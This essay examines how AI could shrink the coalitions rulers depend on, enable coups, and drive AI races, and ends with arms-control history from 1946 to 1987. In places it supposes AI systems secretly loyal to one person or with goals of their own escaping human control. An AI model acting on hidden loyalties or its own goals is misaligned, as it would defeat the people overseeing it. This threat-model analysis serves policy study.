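Selectorate theory takes the size of the coalition as given. We need to know why rulers came to depend on so many people before we can see how AI might change that size.

von Knebel reviews several explanations. Rulers needed mass armies, and it was easier to recruit men who could vote; most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Wars were also expensive, so governments raised taxes and taxpayers demanded a say in return. Industrial employers came to need educated workers, who could bargain for more. The evidence that rulers shared power because they feared armed citizens is weaker, since there is little correlation between gun ownership and democracy. On this view, democracy spread largely because it was useful to the people who already had power.

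*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens influence the state by being necessary to it, as well as by voting and protesting. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, police, officials and judges, and the people who carry out orders may refuse them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If AI systems can do nearly all of this work more cheaply, the state can manage without human cooperation, and has less reason to educate people or listen to them. Nobody has to plan this. Governments would adopt AI because it is efficient, easier to control than officials, and helpful in keeping up with other states.

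Countries that depend on oil revenue are the nearest precedent. Their governments can tax people lightly, buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and ignore most other citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that a government's source of revenue helps determine whether its leader responds to a threat of revolution by offering more public goods or by suppressing the freedoms people need to organise. Revenue that requires little work from citizens, such as oil revenue, makes suppression more likely. Taxes on the profits of a few automated companies would also require little work from citizens.

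Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle because he lives off them. By that reasoning, a ruler who lived off data centres would protect them rather than his subjects.

Citizens might not become poorer. In the selectorate model, leaders with larger budgets spend more on everyone because rivals can offer more, and AI could make budgets enormous. Supporters who already have every luxury would probably also care more about things money can't easily buy, including their own safety. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a prosperous version of their scenario, with less crime, better services and regular elections, in which citizens can no longer change much. Those citizens would depend on the generosity of a government that didn't need them.

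### When someone does it on purpose

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider leaders and company executives who want to depend on fewer people for their power. Their main premise is that anyone who has seized power illegally has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI that replaced them would remove this check. They think the danger would be greatest if AI systems were loyal to one person instead of to the law, if someone had secretly built in that loyalty, or if only a few people had access to the most capable systems. The argument applies to established democracies as well as fragile ones.

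Davidson and co-authors propose safeguards based on these conditions. AI companies and governments would set rules forbidding AI systems to help with a coup, and independent teams would test the systems for compliance and audit them for hidden loyalties. Companies would improve security and disclose what their systems can do. Several independent bodies would have access to the strongest systems, and no one person would direct enough military AI to take over. The co-authors also warn governments against merging AI development into a single project before such protections exist.

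Olson's account of how democracy begins supports the idea of spreading access. He thought democracy emerged when no leader could defeat all the others, as in England in 1689, after decades of conflict that no side had permanently won. The rivals settled for a parliament that included them all and independent judges to protect each from the rest. But Olson added that a balance of power can produce several small autocracies if each rival has a separate territory. Similarly, power could be balanced among five AI companies, but if each answered to one person, the arrangement would not be very democratic.

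80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that people who gained power this way could use AI to keep it, so the harm might last a very long time. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to guard against because it may happen without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, keeping humans in important decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

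### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as if it developed by itself and society merely adapted. They include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow things down, such as strikes, protest movements and political conflict. People react to a technology they expect before it arrives, just as depositors can bring down a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Jedlička therefore expects upheaval before AI could replace everyone, and many more possible futures than these scenarios describe.

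This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but a weaker one to the mechanism behind it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers. If resistance comes early, Jedlička may well be right, but the same protest ten years later could achieve nothing. How much warning people get is therefore crucial, and we can't learn that from either paper.

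AI also might not reduce the number of people armies need. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* contrasts two futures: one where the decisive weapon is a drone flown by a skilled young engineer, and one where it is an AI model owned by a single executive. In the first, states would have to keep a large class of capable people happy. Cheap drones make that future conceivable, but it would last only as long as engineers are needed to fly them.

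The coalition might also change its membership without getting much smaller. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) finds that how autocrats handle economic change depends on how strong the existing elites are. Leaders who fear a coup appease those elites, often by repressing outsiders who threaten the elites' position. About half of all autocracies became more abusive after opening their economies. AI could create a new elite that owes its success to the leader, leaving the leader freer to defy the old one. Kaire sees China as the most relevant case but says we don't yet know how far this will go.

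The old elite still has power, so its reaction matters. Smith (2023) tested an extended version of selectorate theory and found that which way institutions change depends on whether the masses or the elites are the greater threat to the leader. If AI makes the public easier to control, leaders will have more reason to worry about the generals and officials around them, and to replace them.

A leader who relied on AI systems instead of people for protection would take on a new risk. Human subordinates can disobey, but they also notice when something is wrong with the machines. With few people left who could check or intervene, the leader would have to trust that the AI systems were loyal. If the systems had goals of their own, the leader could lose power along with everyone else. Even a selfish leader therefore has a reason for caution, if they believe the danger is real.

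Members of today's winning coalitions have a more immediate reason to want limits. Some may welcome a smaller coalition, because those who stay in it get larger rewards. But each general, minister or party official has to consider the chance that the leader will no longer need them. For now they can still insist on limits, because the leader can't yet govern without them.

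## Why might leaders race to build AI even if all of them fear it?

A selfish leader who thought AI might escape human control would have good reason to slow down if no other country were building it. When a rival is building it too, slowing down is also dangerous, because the rival may get there first. A race is a contest in which states or companies neglect safety because they fear losing to a rival. Two simple games show how leaders who dread the outcome can still race.

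### Two games

Two leaders each choose whether to restrain AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. These invented scores show how much one leader likes each outcome, and the rival's scores follow the same pattern.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| The leader races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The leader restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

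In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival holds back, a leader gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the leader gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing always earns one point more, so the leader doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each leader would gain by breaking the promise even if the other kept it.

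The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. Hunters who work together will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer stag, so a hunter has a reason to leave only if someone else might leave first.

If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint pays at least as well when

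4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, or *p* ≥ 50%.

A leader who sees a 60% chance that the other will choose restraint expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.2 from racing. At 40%, the expected payoffs are 1.6 and 1.8. Two leaders who both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will therefore race if each thinks the other is only 40% likely to choose restraint. Saying so aloud can make matters worse because, as Jervis points out, a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt the hunter.

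### What decides which game they are in

The answer depends on how likely leaders think a disaster is, and how bad it would be compared with the value of winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, gives a simple rule. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone gains *W* if it keeps control. With probability *q* it loses control, which costs every country *D*. If both countries pause, neither gains or loses anything. Building alone is then better than a mutual pause only if

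(1 − *q*) × *W* > *q* × *D*.

If the expected gain from winning the race is greater than the expected loss from disaster, the leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do. Otherwise they are in a stag hunt, where each does better by holding back as long as the others do too. The chance of disaster at which the game changes from the first to the second depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. It is 50% if the two are equally large, 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

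The post concludes that an agreement is feasible whenever the game is a stag hunt, but that it would be extremely fragile just past the threshold where the game becomes one. In the post's model, the loser of a race loses as much as the winner gains, so restraint pays only if the rival's chance of restraining is above (1 − *q*)*W* ÷ *qD*, where *q* is the risk of disaster, *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from disaster. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the risk at 10% would have to be certain that the rival will show restraint. At 15% the leader would need to be 63% sure, and at 20% only 44% sure, so greater fear of AI reduces the trust leaders need.

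A leader may value the possible outcomes differently from the country. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that fast progress could decide whether a particular leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Such a leader might value winning enough to turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and that racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the extra 30% chance is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the expected loss from the added danger is less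 than 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they can settle on mutual restraint, provided that each trusts the other.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear won't stop a race that is already under way. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 to every country. Going first is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230, and letting the rival go first is worth −300. Going first is better by 70 however bad the disaster would be, because it is equally bad whoever causes it. Tan calls the conditions in which countries go ahead despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

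Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues at RAND because Tan assumes that the rival is already racing, while they consider leaders who can still choose. If one leader's restraint would persuade the other to stop, the leader in the example is choosing between −230 for racing and zero for holding back. Tan's conclusion can also fail when the rival won't stop. Suppose that a lone racer would be less hurried, and so would have only a 20% chance of causing the disaster. Staying out would then be worth −200, which is still better than racing. So a leader who believes that restraint would make the world safer has a selfish reason to hold back, which Tan's argument leaves out.

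### Racing to the precipice

Real leaders can also choose how many precautions to skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

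A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting safety slightly gives a team a better chance of winning. It also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance at

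*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each expects to win only one time in five and is less worried about its own shortcuts. Halving the enmity would reduce the risk to zero for two teams, and to 60% for five.

In this model, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their capabilities. If *μ* is 2, so that capability matters more than shortcuts, two teams with an enmity of 1 take full precautions when neither knows any team's capability. If each learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises to 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If each also learns the other's capability, the chance is 42%. The stronger team can then work out how much safety it can maintain, which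 is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, it has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

As an exception, adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough to who wins, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

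Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, racing can be stable, but so can "pacing", in which the firms let safety research catch up. If it is high, only pacing is stable. Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before the other responds.

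The teams in the older model choose once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how reckless to be. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to detect cheating. Governments are more like these firms, at least while progress is slow enough for them to react. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. One result is that players who care less about the future are more likely to race, so a president who thinks only about the next two years is more dangerous in a rivalry as well as at home.

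### The security dilemma

Jervis was more worried about states that only wanted to be left alone. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, which he called the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut Germany off from its colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw a threat of invasion. AI poses the same problem because a system that can find weaknesses in a country's own computer networks can also find them in a rival's.

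According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch trouble on the Continent calmly because, as an island, it would have time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours and couldn't wait until an enemy's intentions were clear. If being a few months behind in AI means permanent defeat, every country is in Austria's position. Countries can trust their rivals a little and see what happens if those that fall behind can catch up.

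How quickly a country would notice cheating also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes this in a simple model of an agreement not to race. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning is worth 2, and losing is worth nothing. If the other side would notice at once, a country that cheats has about an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, no more than keeping the agreement. If it could build a long lead before being noticed, and so had a 90% chance of winning, cheating would be worth less than keeping the agreement only if the risk of disaster were above 44%.

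Trust in today's leader isn't enough either, because leaders can't bind their successors. But officials sometimes make a rivalry look more inevitable than it is. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

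### Is the race forced?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people argue that America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Many of the people who told him this had just said they weren't experts on China.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and responds to two better arguments that the race is forced. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that it could bring lasting dominance, so an agreement not to race would be very unstable. Hunter Ash, a commentator, adds that countries can build nuclear weapons without firing them and can retaliate if attacked, but a country that had stopped work on superintelligence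 couldn't suddenly build one after a rival switched on a working system.

Other dangerous competitions often become less attractive with time. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives the example of overfishing, which becomes less profitable as fish stocks shrink, and everyone can see the decline. AI doesn't run out, and a rival's safety failures may be invisible. Leaders will race for the benefits they believe AI will bring, even if those benefits aren't real.

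*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this definition, any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for disaster, so it can't show whether fear of one would stop anyone from racing.

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, objects that people can race without having a good reason to. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the rival powers to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' effort is no evidence that they contain treasure.

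Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing, that the first superintelligence could defeat any army, is also a reason not to race. If it could, rival states would have cause to attack the data centres before anyone finished building it. If its makers lost control of it, it could defeat them too. And whoever did control it could overwhelm the democracy it was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed states would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to.

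This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive, but a weaker one to a leader who expects AI to bring gradual economic gains. The danger to democracy would also do little to deter a leader who expects to be the one holding power.

Some people accept that there is a race and want the more careful side to win it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power. It used an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would have 4% of the total computing capacity of its US competitor Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027 (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also wants to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls building AI too fast "reckless",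 but warns that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers.

*Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this position, since the leading team can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause now, try to negotiate with China, and resume building, as slowly as possible, only if China were determined to race.

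A lead may also make the other side more reckless. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that could either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they think it would be mild enough. In between, they may pause if they trust each other. But in one case, the leading state pauses out of fear and the other takes the opportunity to race. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, and less tempting when winning brings a smaller advantage or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing.

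Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. Jervis would probably answer that China would feel threatened and speed up its own AI development. A lead mainly reassures the side that has it, and Chinese leaders may well think their side is the careful one.

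Grace has also asked why stopping is so difficult when so few people would have to agree. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk, have all warned about the dangers. They are rich and persuasive, and they could talk to one another and to China's leader. Having so few rivals should help a great deal. In the stag hunt above, a leader with one rival needs to be 50% sure that the rival will show restraint. If five rivals all had to show restraint and decided independently, the leader would need to be about 87% sure of each.

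AI company executives may race despite their fears because they have less freedom than they seem to. Much of their power depends on investors who expect progress and could back someone else. Their jobs also tend to go to people who push ahead and overrate their chances of winning. Heads of government face similar limits, since they have to keep their supporters and can't control their successors. Having only a few leaders involved doesn't solve the problem either, because a prisoner's dilemma can arise between just two players.

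Still, Grace's question shifts the burden of proof to those who call the race unstoppable. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all voiced support after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. They risked little by saying so, but it's hard to maintain that nobody in charge wants to slow down.

### Are the United States and China racing towards the same thing?

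Most of these models assume that both countries want the same prize. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be more interested in building the most advanced AI models, and China in getting AI into wide use. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, says that China is prioritizing AI that is cheap, easy to export and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. On this account, Beijing thinks the country with the most powerful model may not be the dominant one.

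Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's focus on adoption to both government policy and constraints on the industry. If the focus is mainly a choice, an American slowdown might not lead China to race for superintelligence. But if China is focusing on adoption mainly because it lacks chips, it might change course as soon as it had more.

Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are beginning to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal,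 *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The journal may have been giving only its own opinion, and it didn't call for slowing down.

American policy hasn't been a simple race to superintelligence either. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, but Katzke and Futerman found that the dominant view in US politics was still to keep a general technological advantage over China. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) question how real the race is. They compare the alarm in January 2025 over a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the reaction to Sputnik in 1957, when people took a satellite the size of a beach ball as proof that America was falling behind.

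The evidence suggests that the American and Chinese governments have overlapping but different aims, and that some companies in both countries are more eager for superintelligence than their governments are. A race is still possible. Chinese companies can follow close behind the leading American models, and release cheap versions, without any national plan to overtake them. To an American president, the shrinking lead would look much the same as if China had decided to race.

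## How did leaders handle nuclear and biological weapons?

American and Soviet leaders spent four decades in the kind of rivalry those games describe, and historians can now read many of the cables, minutes and diaries that record their discussions. The two sides failed to agree on anything in 1946, but the treaties they signed in 1963 and 1987 worked, at least for a while. The Soviet Union also signed a treaty in 1972 that it went on to violate on a huge scale.

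### 1946: the bomb nobody would give up

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The U.S. Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two officials who led the work, proposed handing that monopoly to the United Nations. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the others who wrote most of it thought that inspectors alone could never stop a determined government from diverting uranium into bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material, while governments could still operate safer reactors under licence. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would itself be a violation.

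As a further precaution, the authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system broke down (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan in June 1946. Baruch changed the plan to leave most mining to private companies, demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and stop the Soviet Union from using its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* described an almost uniformly favourable reaction in the mainstream American press, but delegates privately called the veto clause unrealistic. The argument about it lasted for months, although Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was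 the threat of war, which a country can make without winning a vote.

The order of events mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by letting foreigners survey its uranium and other resources, while America kept its bombs until a late stage. If the process then collapsed, America would have lost little and learned a great deal. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only America had any, and each would punish violators under its own laws. In the stag hunt, a country that restrains itself alone does worst, and each side's plan required the other to take that risk first.

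Truman had political reasons to propose international control of atomic weapons, but few to make concessions. The proposal pleased a public that was frightened of atomic war, and if the talks failed he could blame Moscow. Concessions were riskier, especially after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946. Truman also thought he could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, and he could silence doubters by citing secrets they weren't allowed to see. Two senior science advisers had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Copying the American project would have cost about 7% of one year's Soviet national output, according to a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman, which makes Groves's estimate look odd. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that America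 should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

Stalin had no voters to please, but an agreement would have opened a closed country to foreign inspectors and left America with the knowledge of how to build a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945. The historian David Holloway traces what followed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Molotov. In October 1946 a scientist advising the Soviet delegation warned that the delegation's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but work on the bomb continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never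 have given up the bomb.

Both leaders therefore gained more from making proposals than they would have from an agreement. In December the UN commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had given up anything. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

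Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, did argue for an early deal, putting his case to the cabinet just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he did so then because he could hope for a legacy at little personal risk.

### 1963: a treaty that let both sides keep testing

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated by letters that took hours to encode, send and translate. Towards the end, Khrushchev had his replies read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline. Agreement was easy because neither side had to give up any weapons, and a leader who wants to avoid an accidental war benefits when his rival can reach him quickly.

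A ban on nuclear tests was harder. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union at least seven times a year. Khrushchev offered two or three visits and regarded anything more as spying. In July 1963 the negotiators solved the problem by leaving underground tests out. In less than two weeks they agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect without entering the other.

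Kennedy took a political risk with the treaty. Many Americans feared radioactive fallout, which scientists had found in milk and children's teeth, but the treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and early letters to Congress ran about fifteen to one against it. Kennedy reportedly told aides that he would gladly lose the next election over it. He campaigned hard for the treaty and won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, by promising vigorous underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories and the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly. By September, polls showed about 80% support, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. Kennedy was assassinated two months later, so nobody knows how the treaty would have affected his 1964 campaign.

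With the treaty, Khrushchev could show his colleagues that coexistence with America brought results, and he could save some money. In return he accepted a worse quarrel with China, whose leaders denounced the treaty as a betrayal.

Neither country gave up much militarily. Both had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and each carried out about twice as many tests after 1963 as before. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, but it did much more for public health, because fallout declined worldwide, including in countries that had no say in the talks. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

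### 1969: giving up the weapons nobody wanted

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. On the face of it, this is the most generous of the four acts, since Nixon gave up an entire class of weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own.

Nixon gave up very little by renouncing biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, their effect depends on the weather, and they may spread to the army that released them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some capability, but Nixon agreed with his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who saw little use for it. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that restraint was also in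 America's own interest, because biological weapons are cheap and by developing them America was showing poorer countries how to threaten it.

The decision also helped Nixon at home. Protesters had filled Washington ten days earlier to demand an end to the Vietnam War, and critics were attacking the army's use of tear gas and herbicides in the war. The year before, thousands of sheep had died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas nearby. Most of this anger was about chemicals, but the public also feared biological weapons, and the generals could do without them. Nixon kept the tear gas, herbicides and lethal chemical weapons, though he promised not to use the lethal ones first.

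The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon privately called it a "jackass treaty".

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders created an organisation called Biopreparat, which pretended to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992.

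America probably lost little security by renouncing weapons it never meant to use. But the treaty failed to protect anyone from the country most able to break it. Inspections might have helped, but they would have been difficult because vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as anthrax factories. When other countries drafted an inspection agreement in 2001, the United States rejected it, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets.

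### 1986 and 1987: almost everything, then something

Ronald Reagan, who had come to dread nuclear war while in office, met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. Within two days they were discussing how to eliminate all nuclear weapons in ten years. Gorbachev's one condition was that Reagan confine tests of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US missile defense research program, to the laboratory for that decade. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

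Reagan's horror of nuclear weapons was sincere. It made him willing to abolish them, but also unwilling to give up the shield, which he had promised to the American public. He was also far more willing to abolish nuclear weapons than the people around him were. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, flew to see him the next month to argue for keeping a nuclear deterrent, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned him about the risks of giving up ballistic missiles.

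In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for one type of weapon. The treaty he and Reagan signed that December eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

Gorbachev was less generous than these numbers make him look, because American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes, while the Soviet missiles he gave up couldn't reach the contiguous United States. He also needed a calmer relationship with the West to spend less on the army. But the concessions lost him support among his generals, who were furious that he included the Oka missile, which they insisted was too short-range to count. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss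 his defence minister and other senior officers. Some military leaders later supported the 1991 coup against him, although by then they had many other grievances.

Reagan faced less danger. He couldn't run again, the treaty was popular, and he needed a success after a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Conservative activists ran advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain, but his long record as an anti-communist made the charge hard to believe. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

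Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice and lived beside one of its missile factories. No Soviet leader before Gorbachev would have allowed this. The right to inspect ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The Trump administration left the treaty in August 2019, citing the Russian missile and complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build as many such missiles as it liked.

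### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Military value of what leaders might give up | Could each side check? | Pressure at home | Leaders' conviction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Very high | Only with foreigners inside both countries | For talks, against concessions | Weak | No agreement |
| 1963 | Modest | Yes, from outside | Fear of fallout, doubtful generals | Strong in Kennedy | Both largely complied |
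| 1969–72 | Low for America | Hardly at all | Mostly about chemicals | Weak in Nixon | Vast Soviet violation |
| 1987 | High in Europe | Yes, with inspectors | Popular with the US public, unpopular with Soviet generals | Strong in both | Missiles destroyed, collapse in 2019 |

Military value best explains which weapons leaders were willing to give up. They refused to give up nuclear weapons when those seemed decisive, and the United States gave up biological weapons when it had more destructive nuclear weapons to rely on. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the exception, because the missiles it eliminated had great military value, but each side gave up missiles the other feared.

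Verification seems to have affected whether countries kept their promises more than whether they made them. The Soviet Union willingly signed a biological weapons treaty that nobody could verify. Verification also shaped what negotiators asked for, as in 1963, when they banned only the nuclear tests they could detect.

Public pressure pushed leaders to negotiate but didn't determine the outcome. Americans feared nuclear weapons in both 1946 and 1963, but Truman could answer that fear with a proposal, while Kennedy needed a treaty. A leader's own conviction mattered most when he had to overrule his own side. Gorbachev overruled his side on the Oka missile and on inspectors, and he is the clearest example among these cases of a leader giving up something his supporters wanted to keep.

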